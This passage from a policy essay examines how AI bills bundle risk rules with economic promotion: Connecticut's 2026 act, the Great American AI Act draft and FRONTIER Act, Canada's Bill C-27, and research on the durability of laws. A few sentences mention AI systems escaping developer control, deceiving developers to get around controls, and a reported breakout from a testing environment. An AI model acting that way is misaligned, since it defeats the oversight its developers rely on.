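The 2026 changes don't seem to have won any votes in the Senate. The count was the same as in 2025, and so were the four opponents, whom the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) names as Sampson, Tony Hwang, Eric Berthel and Ryan Fazio. The House had been waiting for Governor Lamont to change his position, and he did. Any explanation of the bill's passage therefore has to include why he changed it.

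Training money is unlikely to have secured the deal, because all three bills included an AI academy and the state was already paying for one by 2026. The promotional spending also seems to have shrunk in the week before the vote, which would be surprising if the deal depended on it. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis's April 14 cost estimate for an earlier draft included $550,000 to $2.5 million for the Comptroller's office. In the version the Senate passed a week later, the Comptroller's main role was an optional seat on the steering committee of a health AI competition.

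The sandbox is a slightly more likely reason for Lamont to have signed, because he had asked for one in both years. But Maroney's 2025 bill already contained a sandbox plan, and Lamont still threatened to veto it. The 2026 act doesn't create a sandbox either, although Lamont announced that it does. Section 3 requires the economic development commissioner to draw up a plan and recommend legislation by January 2028. Lamont might have valued a sandbox more in 2026, after his own bill had stalled, but a requirement to plan one seems unlikely to have persuaded him to sign a bill he would otherwise have vetoed.

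The bill's weaker duties explain more of the outcome. Removing the reasonable-care requirement wasn't enough in 2025, since Lamont still objected. Maroney then cut much further. The 2025 disclosure rules covered lending, housing, education and employment. The 2026 rules cover only employment, and they drop the explanation and appeal after an adverse decision. On discrimination, Maroney's bill also moved most of the way to Lamont's position, which was to state that existing law applies. Under Lamont's own 2025 bill, using AI would generally not have been a defense to a legal claim, and sections 13 and 14 of the act apply the same rule to claims of employment discrimination.

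The child-safety provisions were new to the package, and Lamont wanted them. Parents and digital rights groups argued that session that HB 5037 put the state in the place of parents and that age checks would require collecting more personal data. A joint bill with Maroney gave the child-safety provisions a second group of supporters. If this was a logroll, Lamont and Maroney were trading support for each other's risk rules, Lamont's on children and Maroney's on employment and frontier developers, and the economic measures played a minor part. When the House passed the bill, the governor's spokesperson put protections first, "especially" for children.

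Lamont also said he changed his mind because he realized that neither the federal government nor social media companies were doing much, as WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* reported from the signing. This explanation deserves some caution, because politicians often attribute a compromise to something they have learned, and Congress had been inactive in 2024 too. But the politics of chatbots had changed. Senator Saud Anwar told the Senate about a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him, and House members of both parties spoke more about urgency than about business costs. O'Keefe's objection to going first had also weakened. Marmor and colleagues list eight other states with laws on companion chatbots. On broad discrimination duties, by contrast, Colorado had become a warning to other states.

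Lamont probably signed because the bill now required little of ordinary businesses and contained child-safety rules he wanted, which were becoming harder to oppose. These three changes came together, so the record can't show how much each one mattered. An academy and a sandbox plan were not enough to win his support, because the 2025 bill had both. They may still have helped by making it easier for supporters to call the bill pro-business. Nobody knows how Lamont would have treated the 2026 duties without the promotion measures, because Maroney never sent him that bill.

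### Who enforces it, and with what money

The act gives most enforcement to the Attorney General and most promotion to colleges and the economic development department, so it does not create an AI agency responsible for both. The Connecticut General Assembly's statement of the bill's original purpose includes an AI Policy Office, but the final text does not.

| Duty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|
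| Written terms for AI subscriptions | Attorney General | October 1, 2026 |
| Whistleblower protection at frontier developers | Attorney General | October 1, 2026; anonymous channel by January 1, 2027 |
| Data marking AI-made images, audio and video | Attorney General | October 1, 2026 |
| No "the AI did it" defense in employment discrimination cases | State human rights commission and courts | October 1, 2026 |
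| Telling the state whether layoffs relate to AI | Labor Department receives the notices; the section sets no penalty | October 1, 2026 |
| Safety rules for AI companions | Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
| Notices about AI in employment decisions | Attorney General | October 1, 2027 |
| Limits on minors' social media feeds | Department of Consumer Protection | January 1, 2028 |

Most violations count as unfair trade practices, and the act bars the people affected from suing over most of its duties. Applicants who never get their notice depend on the Attorney General to act. For employment violations up to the end of 2027, the Attorney General may first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

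A frontier developer that punishes a whistleblower faces a fine of up to $1,000 per violation, two millionths of the revenue that makes a developer "large" under the act. The more serious threat is a court order, which the company can't put on hold while it appeals.

The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) estimates that the Attorney General needs seven more staff: three lawyers, two technology analysts, a program manager and a paralegal. They would cost $483,556 in the fiscal year ending June 2027 and $628,075 in the next, excluding benefits. The first-year cost is more than three times the $150,000 for coordinating AI programs among colleges, and the note assigns no cost to the sandbox plan. These estimates count against the suspicion that combined laws fund promotion but neglect enforcement.

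But the estimate does not fund the seven posts. Although WSHU reported that the law funds AI literacy programs, the act contains no appropriation, and several programs have to operate "within available appropriations", including a fellowship meant to give the Attorney General's office technical help. The fiscal note describes an account for computer science education, which the act opens to workforce programs, as "not currently funded". The academy, by contrast, received its own line in the 2025 budget, a year before the Attorney General had any new AI duties to enforce. Without budget money for the new posts, the office has to enforce the rules against AI companies with its existing staff, which would put the rules at risk of being weakly enforced.

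Nothing in the act makes the benefits depend on obeying the rules. The sandbox may even weaken the duties, since the act describes a program that lets firms test products under "reduced licensure, regulatory and other legal requirements". The legislature that receives the commissioner's plan in 2028 will decide which requirements to reduce. By then, the employment notices will have been in force for only a few months.

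## Congress and Canada: packages that stalled or were split

Merging several bills helped win the support of Connecticut's governor in 2026, but a merger can also lose votes. Suppose a bill has four titles, and a different 15 of a chamber's 100 members find each one unacceptable. Each title would pass on its own by 85 to 15, but the whole bill would fail by 40 to 60. Unlike A and B in the earlier example, who each accepted a part they mildly disliked, these 60 members would vote no even if they liked the other three titles.

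On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a package that seemed to face this danger. The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Within ten days it had opponents in industry, civil society and the labor movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

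### Four titles and one trade

Title I of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contained most of the risk rules, which would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Twice a year, a licensed private auditor would report on whether each company had followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and also work to speed up the adoption of AI. Another section would protect whistleblowers.

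The other three titles were mostly promotional:

- Title II, on the workforce, covered AI teaching in schools, scholarships, AI centers at community colleges, and better data on how AI affects jobs.
- Title III, on cybersecurity, renewed a 2015 cybersecurity law and supported the people who maintain critical open-source software.
- Title IV, on research, included test facilities, prize challenges, a national computing resource for researchers, and work on liquid cooling.

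McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft absorbed several earlier bipartisan bills. Many of these measures therefore came with their own supporters.

The central trade was in Title I, where supporters of regulation would get federal audits in return for accepting preemption of some state laws. For three years, no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. States would keep their general laws and their power over how people deploy and use AI. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan eventually agreed, citing the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

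They would have gained less than it might seem, because the draft's duties closely tracked laws in California and New York and a bill awaiting signature in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Much of Title I would therefore have replaced duties that the largest developers already faced or soon would. The timing also favored the companies, since preemption would begin on the day the act became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. Preemption and the requirements for safety plans and audits would all expire three years after enactment, so the states would give up three years of authority for roughly two years of federal audits. The whistleblower protections had no end date.

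The draft's expiry date would also let any one veto player end the audits by refusing to renew them, whereas repeal normally requires all of them to agree. Preemption would lapse at the same time, so the companies would have a reason to bargain, although they could ask for preemption alone.

### A safety test that counts benefits

Auditors would judge each plan against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The draft defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

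The test allows more danger from a model with greater expected benefits. For example, a hypothetical model that still has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm after its developer's precautions has an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion, but an equally dangerous model with expected benefits of $8 billion would fail.

The test also compares totals, so a developer can pass it without taking cheap precautions. Suppose the first developer could halve the risk by spending another $10 million. That would avoid $5 billion in expected harm, but the definition doesn't require it because the model has already passed. Under ordinary negligence law, courts usually consider whether a further precaution was worth its cost, and here it obviously would be.

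There is a reasonable case for counting a model's benefits, because no useful model has zero risk and American regulators often weigh costs against benefits. But somebody has to estimate those benefits before many people have used the model, and much of the information will come from the company that wants to release it. The people who would benefit may also not be the people in danger.

The draft was even weaker on what would happen after a bad audit. It listed penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, withholding access or records, or misleading the government about the results, but none for failing the audit itself. A developer would have to report what it had done about the auditor's recommendations, "if any." It would also commit a violation if it broke the published plan that it had written for itself.

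Economic promotion was therefore part of how the main risk rule defined "safe enough". Removing the workforce and research titles could not remove it from that rule.

### Who objected

Most of the recorded criticism was about preemption. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over it before the draft came out, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that unions and nonprofits immediately criticized the preemption provision. McGuireWoods quotes a statement from the House Democrats' own AI commission, which thought the draft too small for the problem. Companies had different reasons to object, including frequent audits and a preemption that would soon expire.

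The unions opposed the draft even though it devoted a whole title to workers. They had good reason to, because the draft asked them to accept limits on state lawmaking and the title offered workers little they could use in return. Its subtitle on "worker protections and adjustment assistance" has seven sections. The first concerns what employers disclose when they give notice of mass layoffs. The other six cover job forecasts, a forecasting prize, a list of in-demand occupations, two reports and a study of a possible assistance program.

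Still, the draft would have left states free to regulate how employers use AI, which is the subject of most state rules on AI at work, so the unions' immediate loss would have been modest. They may have worried more about the precedent, since Congress could later displace state laws on use as well as development. The draft would also have displaced state laws on the development of any AI model, including small models that the federal duties did not cover.

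A single provision attracted most of the opposition to the bill, and the promotional titles were not valuable enough to that provision's opponents to make up for it. There is little sign that anyone opposed the bill because of scholarships or liquid cooling, so the case looks little like the example of four titles with four separate sets of opponents.

The draft's breadth could also slow it down even if no one objected to its contents. The House sends a bill to each committee whose subjects it covers, and each can hold hearings, demand changes or do nothing. The draft touched commerce, science, education, labor, homeland security, financial crime and the courts, so it could easily have gone to five or six committees. Leaders can set deadlines or go around a committee, but they do that for bills they have made a priority. Krutz found that leaders were more likely to attach a bill to an omnibus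 if it was split among many committees, which fits this problem. The Great American AI Act was broad enough to need that help, but it was itself the large package and had no urgent bill to be attached to.

### What changed when the sponsors split it

The package was soon split into separate bills. One on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation followed in June, and on July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules alone as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress needed a bill that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

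The House sent the new bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. Its duties differ considerably from the draft's, as a comparison with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows:

| | Draft, June 4 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
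| Outside check that they follow it | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Outside check that it is good enough | Same developers, twice a year | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years; at least twice a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days at first, then renewable 90-day orders |
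| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Money for enforcement | $100 million a year authorized for three years, plus fees | No sum; fees to cover registration |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |

Dropping the promotional titles had a mixed effect on the strength of the rules. The emergency power is a large addition. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the same section would bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

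The FRONTIER Act extends some duties to developers the draft exempted, but it applies the stricter audit to far fewer companies. The draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, however much they spent. Under the Act, anyone who trains a large enough model has to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. For a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, the draft would have required an outside auditor to assess whether its safeguards were adequate. Under the Act, the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own plan.

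The new bill also changes the definition of a serious incident. It adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. It replaces the draft's category for any failure of a model's safety measures with one for harm from a catastrophic risk, so a safeguard that failed without causing harm would no longer be reportable for that reason alone.

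Funding and enforcement were also separated. The draft authorized $300 million over three years for the Center's work, including overseeing the audits. The FRONTIER Act gives the audits to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would not run the Center. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, calls this post in effect "an at-will appointee with no budget." The draft at least named a figure, though Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately and might not have done so.

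The Canary Institute's analysis identifies another weakness in the FRONTIER Act, that nothing ties preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties to publish information, for instance as a violation of free speech, states would still be barred from imposing their own, even though the sponsors had traded preemption for the federal duties. One sentence making preemption depend on the duties would fix this.

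### Did splitting the bill help?

The same six members, three from each party, backed both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the workforce, cybersecurity and research titles, so their support did not depend on those titles. No new members joined when the bill was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), in a record from early September, shows the same six sponsors and no action after July 23.

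The new version was better received outside Congress. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge moved to support it after the sponsors narrowed the preemption, which had been the group's main objection. The office has an interest in the story, but the reason it gives is specific and unrelated to the number of titles. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more guarded. It preferred the new bill to the draft but objected to the missing whistleblower channel.

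The effects of these changes are hard to separate because the sponsors removed three titles, narrowed the preemption and rewrote the duties all at once. In the July release, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, also said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, so a risk bill of any length would probably have been better received in late July than in early June.

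Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. The update would make federal law a minimum by preserving stronger state laws, which answers the most common objection to both earlier versions. It also removes much of what Obernolte had sought from a Democratic partner, because a developer that must meet both federal rules and stricter California rules gains little from a national standard.

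By early December 2026, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the bill on the Center had become law, and the original package remained a draft. The package's breadth would have slowed it, but the dispute over state authority continued after the measures were split into separate bills. This suggests that packaging was not the main cause of the trouble. The exception is the pairing of audits with preemption, which the sponsors could not drop because it was the reason they were working together.

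### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

Republicans had tried a year earlier to get preemption without offering any federal duties in return. In May 2025, the House passed a large tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI regulation.

The bill used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a measure by simple majority but excludes provisions that have only an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. That rule could have excluded a plain ban on state AI laws, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. The later version would have required states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents argued that the wording could also endanger money states were already counting on from the existing $42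 billion broadband program.

Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and on performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium and then passed the rest of the bill.

The vote is a poor measure of how senators felt about preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision because by then it was clearly going to lose. The earlier negotiations suggest senators were much more closely divided.

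The moratorium probably got further in a package than it could have alone. It passed the House in a bill that Republican leaders badly needed, and at least one member who voted for that bill later said she hadn't known the moratorium was there. But reconciliation allows senators to offer amendments one after another before the final vote. As in the three-legislator example when the chair allows a motion to strike, they could vote to remove the moratorium alone. Unlike in that example, the rest of the package could pass easily without it, so no senator had to protect the moratorium to save the tax cuts.

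The broadband money was meant as leverage, but it may have added opponents, because it gave states with no strong view on AI regulation a reason to worry about their funding. So packaging helped the moratorium a lot at the beginning but did some harm at the end. The moratorium failed mainly because it offered nothing to people who wanted AI rules, since it would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

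House Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry preemption that autumn. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes their interest in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Opponents in Congress objected in a letter to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The final defense bill left preemption out, this time without a dramatic floor vote. That fits the evidence from congressional staff that leaders avoid add-ons that could lose the package votes. President Trump turned to an executive order that December, again using broadband money as leverage.

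### Canada's Bill C-27

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. The bill combined a new privacy law for businesses, a tribunal to hear privacy appeals, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have required the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and to notify the government if serious harm was likely. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

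This package differed in pairing AIDA with privacy reform rather than grants, but it still shows what can happen when a risk rule has to wait for another measure.

Members of Parliament voted on AIDA separately from the rest of the bill at second reading, the stage at which the House of Commons approves a bill in principle. Both parts passed in April 2023, and the whole bill went to a single committee. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little on AIDA and left too many of its details unspecified. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments, including a list of high-impact uses. The committee began going through the bill clause by clause in spring 2024, starting with privacy, but it stalled over the tribunal and never reached AIDA.

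A dispute over government documents then blocked most business in the House of Commons from the autumn. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, ending the session and killing every unfinished government bill.

The immediate cause of C-27's failure was the end of the session, which would also have ended a separate AI bill at the same stage. Packaging had already delayed AIDA by putting it behind a long argument about a privacy tribunal. A separate bill could have started its own committee review in 2023. But AIDA was the least finished part of C-27, and its problems also took up time that the committee could have spent on privacy. Alone, it might have moved faster or made no progress. Packaging seems to have contributed more to the failure in Canada than it did in Congress, but there is no good way to tell whether it was decisive.

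The government could fund AI promotion without passing the bill. The federal budget of April 2024 announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing. It also set aside C$5.1 million for the office that was supposed to enforce AIDA. The government launched its computing strategy in December 2024, a month before C-27 lapsed, including the AI duties.

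## What research on the survival of laws predicts for combined laws

In Canada, the government's computing money went ahead while the AI duties died in Parliament. A later legislature can produce a similar split in a combined law by cutting one half and keeping the other. Research on how long laws last, most of it about Congress, gives some guidance on which half is more at risk.

### How often laws change or die

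In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why later Congresses amend some significant laws soon after passage and leave others alone. A law was more likely to change if it passed under divided government, when neither party controlled both Congress and the presidency, or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. According to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Maltzman and Shipan also found that laws with more votes against them were more likely to change later. These results cover change of any kind, including amendments that strengthen a law.

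Research on the survival of laws supports conflicting predictions for a combined law. A training fund that raises support from 51 percent to 70 percent should make the law safer. But the added supporters want different things, and Maltzman and Shipan found that diverse coalitions produced less durable laws. Their study can't show which effect is larger, because they measured diversity by party control and ideology, not by the mix of subjects in a bill.

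A rule can also weaken before anyone amends it if people expect it to change. In a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, Maltzman argues that people won't invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to revise or rescind. A vendor that thinks the audit duty will be gone in two years may put off complying.

Outright repeal is much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. For Republicans, who returned to power this way in 1995, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would have increased the chance of repeal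 by 208 percent, according to *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*, the researchers' own summary on LegBranch. For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

Their later book, *Congress in Reverse* (2020), extends this work. According to Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, the book finds that repeals are most likely within ten years of a law's passage and much less likely after that, and it finds little evidence that lawmakers repeal laws because the laws work badly. If that holds for AI laws, a hostile new majority may repeal an audit duty even if it has worked well.

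In a 2010 study, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined the deaths of federal spending programs. Patashnik and Zelizer cite their estimate that a program has a 1 percent chance of dying in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly declines. The risk is higher when the Congress that inherits a program differs in party makeup from the one that created it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik put the chance that a young program will die or mutate at 4 to 5 percent a year. Over ten years, these rates would leave about 90 percent of programs alive but only 60 to 66 percent alive and unchanged. Agencies seem less safe than programs. Lewis (2002) found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, with political turnover among the main causes.

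Patashnik followed six reforms closely in *Reforms at Risk* instead of counting hundreds. Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of the book, describes what happened to each:

| Reform | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Airline deregulation (1978) | Lasted |
| Tax Reform Act (1986) | Unravelled; Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005 |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act (1988) | Congress repealed it about a year later |
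| Emissions trading for acid rain (1990) | Lasted |
| Simpler federal purchasing (1990s) | Rules stayed simpler, but officials went back to avoiding risk |
| Cuts to farm subsidies (1996) | Substantial subsidies had returned by 2002 |

Airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress also closed the board that had protected airlines from competition. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but left the process for writing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists could win new ones. Patashnik calls benefits added to help pass a reform "side payments," and promotional measures in an AI bill fit this description well. Kamarck notes that side payments can also help the affected groups accept a reform afterwards, but that too many of them helped defeat a climate bill in 2008.

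None of these studies measures omnibus packaging directly, so they don't show whether an audit duty lasts longer when the same law creates a training fund. Maltzman and Shipan follow whole laws, so a combined law could count as amended even if Congress changed only its training title. Berry, Burden and Howell follow spending programs, which would include the training fund but not the audit duty. Ragusa and Birkhead count major repeals, so their count would omit a duty that Congress only narrowed. All of the studies concern federal law, while most American AI rules come from the states.

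State referendums allow a cleaner comparison. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter* compares measures since 1900 that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points, which should be otherwise similar. A century later, just under 80 percent of the measures that barely passed were in place, against just under 40 percent of those that barely failed, many of which had passed at a later attempt. So getting a rule passed can matter for a very long time. To test packaging this well, researchers would need laws in which something close to chance decided whether a rule came with a subsidy, and nobody seems to have found any.

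### Recipients protect their own benefit

Policy feedback is the main reason to expect promotional measures to protect a law. In the invented AI bill, community colleges receive $20 million, hire teachers and enroll students. The teachers now have jobs to lose and the students have courses to lose, and the colleges already have an association that can bring them to the capitol. A legislator who wants to cut the program then faces a few thousand angry people, while each taxpayer would save a few dollars at most and probably wouldn't notice. Social Security, the federal pension program, is the classic American example. It gave older people money and a reason to take part in politics, and they became the country's most politically active age group.

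A law's benefits often fail to create a group that will defend it. In the 1960s, the Model Cities program was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, its sponsors spread the same total across 227 congressional districts, according to Patashnik and Zelizer. No district got enough to make the program worth defending, and Congress folded it into another one a few years later. Delaying benefits can also weaken support. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937 but would not have received regular pensions until 1942, and Congress had to start payments earlier to build support. A combined AI law that spreads small grants across every district, starting in three years, would have both problems. Connecticut's $500,000 AI academy is unlikely to create much of a lobby.

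Recipients may become more active when they expect to lose a benefit. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu argue in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* that a serious threat of repeal makes people notice a benefit and fear losing it, which can build support even when the parties are bitterly divided. However, Patashnik (2022) points out in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* that most feedback research dates from a less divided period. The successes it describes may therefore be a poor guide to the present.

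Even when the process works, the colleges have little reason to defend the audit duty. The duty's own feedback mostly works against it, because laws that impose losses can provoke organized opposition, as *Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) argues. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major campaigns since 1900 to repeal domestic measures, which targeted Prohibition, part of a 1947 labor law and the Affordable Care Act. All three grew out of unusually far-reaching regulation, and only the campaign against Prohibition succeeded.

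The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, is probably the closest match to a combined AI law. It subsidized insurance and also required most people to have it. In 2017, Republicans failed to repeal the act, and its main benefits survived, but they did reduce the penalty for being uninsured to $0, which left the requirement unenforced. The comparison isn't perfect, because the requirement applied to millions of individuals, who were much more numerous than AI companies but less organized.

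Some duties do gain defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that reforms with thinly spread benefits sometimes last because service providers earn substantial income from them. Under an AI audit rule, those providers would be licensed auditors. They would have a far better reason than any college to oppose repeal, and the legislature could create this group without spending promotional money.

### Two risks over five years

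Suppose a combined law's subsidy has a 2 percent chance of being cut each year, its risk rule has a 10 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. The subsidy's chance of lasting five years is then 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, while the risk rule's chance is 0.90⁵, or about 59 percent.

| After five years | Share of combined laws |
|---|---|
| Both survive | 53% |
| Only the subsidy survives | 37% |
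| Only the rule survives | 6% |
| Neither survives | 4% |

After ten years, the share of laws with only the subsidy left would rise to 53 percent. These rates are invented, though the subsidy's 2 percent is between the two estimates for young federal programs. No study gives a comparable figure for risk rules.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a new majority might cut both halves in one bill or trade the rule away to save the subsidy. But if 90 percent of subsidies and 59 percent of rules survive, between 31 and 41 percent of these laws will keep the subsidy and lose the rule, however the two risks are related. The share is at least 31 percent because 90 percent of the laws keep their subsidy and at most 59 percent can also keep their rule. It can't exceed 41 percent because that is the share of rules that fail.

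Lowering the risk to the rule itself would help. If the subsidy's recipients also defended the rule and halved its yearly risk to 5 percent, the rule and the subsidy would both survive in 70 percent of cases instead of 53 percent.

### Crop support and food aid

Since 1973, Congress has usually renewed crop support and food aid together in a large farm bill. Rural members wanted crop support, urban members wanted food aid, and each group needed the other's votes. The 2018 farm bill passed the Senate 87 to 13 and the House 369 to 47. Farm bills run for only about five years, so neither side could take its benefit and abandon the other for good. Legislators A and B lacked this protection because they traded only once.

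The trade broke down in the 2025 budget law. Republicans used reconciliation, so they needed no Democratic votes in the Senate. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and the House gave final approval 218 to 214.

The law's nutrition section cuts federal spending by almost $187 billion over ten years, according to a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. CBO (2025) estimates that one provision alone will lower the average monthly food benefit in 2034 from $227 to $213. But the law increased crop support, adding 30 million acres on which farmers can receive payments and $6 billion for crop insurance, according to the House Agriculture Committee (2026). The whole agriculture title saves only $121 billion, according to House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes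 the Deficit* (2025), which implies that the title's other parts raise spending by about $66 billion.

Farmers and their representatives had protected food aid for decades because they needed urban votes. Once they could get more crop support without those votes, most farm-state Republicans voted to cut food aid. This is a bad sign for a risk rule, because food aid lost even though it had roughly 40 million recipients of its own. Conservation duties are linked to crop support differently, because farmers must meet them to receive the payments.

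### Clean-energy credits

The same budget law cut back the Inflation Reduction Act, the Biden administration's main climate law. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, put the value of the act's tax incentives at up to $730 billion over ten years. They identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal, partly because of the money going to their districts. Eighteen House Republicans had already asked the Speaker not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely." Early in 2025, Ragusa thought the act had a good chance of surviving, partly for this reason.

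Most of those Republicans gave way. The 2025 law ended the incentives for buying electric vehicles and the long-term credits for wind and solar power, according to Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, a March 2026 interview with the political scientist Alexander Gazmararian. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill. Two more no votes would have defeated it in a tie, so the 32 had far more than enough votes to save the credits. Ragusa had predicted that wholesale repeal would be difficult, though, and Congress did leave parts of the act in place.

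Ragusa argues that repeal is usually harder than enactment because a repeal bill offers legislators a plain choice between the old policy and the present one, with little to trade. The 2025 law avoided this problem partly by combining the cuts with tax reductions that nearly every Republican wanted. A member who wanted to save a battery factory's credits would have had to defeat the whole package. Bundling can therefore help a sponsor pass a combined law and also help a later majority dismantle it.

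The recipients also defended the act less than its designers had hoped. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not, and found no sign that the factories had increased the Democratic vote in 2024. They then interviewed people near two battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, which were expected to create 1,700 and 5,000 jobs. Local leaders had worked hard to get state money for their plant but showed no general support for clean-energy incentives, and many thought the plant was safe even if Congress cut the federal incentives. In December 2025, Ford announced that both plants would shift away from electric vehicles and that many of the Kentucky workers would lose their jobs.

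Timing made this worse because many of the Michigan plant's future workers had not yet been hired or moved to the area, so they could not organize. Neighbors who disliked the plant already lived there, and in August 2024 their candidates won three seats on the township board.

Gazmararian and two colleagues surveyed 5,000 people in 2024 and matched their answers to project locations. People who lived closer to a project were more likely to have noticed the investments but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. They gave governors much more of the credit. Gazmararian told Heatmap that governors had issued statements on two thirds of the manufacturing projects, and administration officials on about half.

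Neither study measured lobbying by companies, and voters can value a factory without rewarding the president's party for it. Still, the findings weaken the assumption that people who benefit from a law will automatically defend it. If people living near a plant where thousands of jobs had been promised didn't connect it with a federal tax credit, a student on an AI course is unlikely to connect the course with an audit rule in the same law.

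### Why the chip subsidies did better

Ragusa's forecast was right for the CHIPS and Science Act, another 2022 law, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. Trump had called the law a "disaster," and House Speaker Mike Johnson said at one point that Republicans "probably will" try to repeal it. But Congress left the factory grants in place, and the 2025 budget law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent of the investment.

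| Benefit | Votes at enactment | Treatment in the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Crop support | 2018 farm bill: Senate 87–13, House 369–47 | Increased |
| Food aid | Same bill and votes | Cut by almost $187 billion over ten years |
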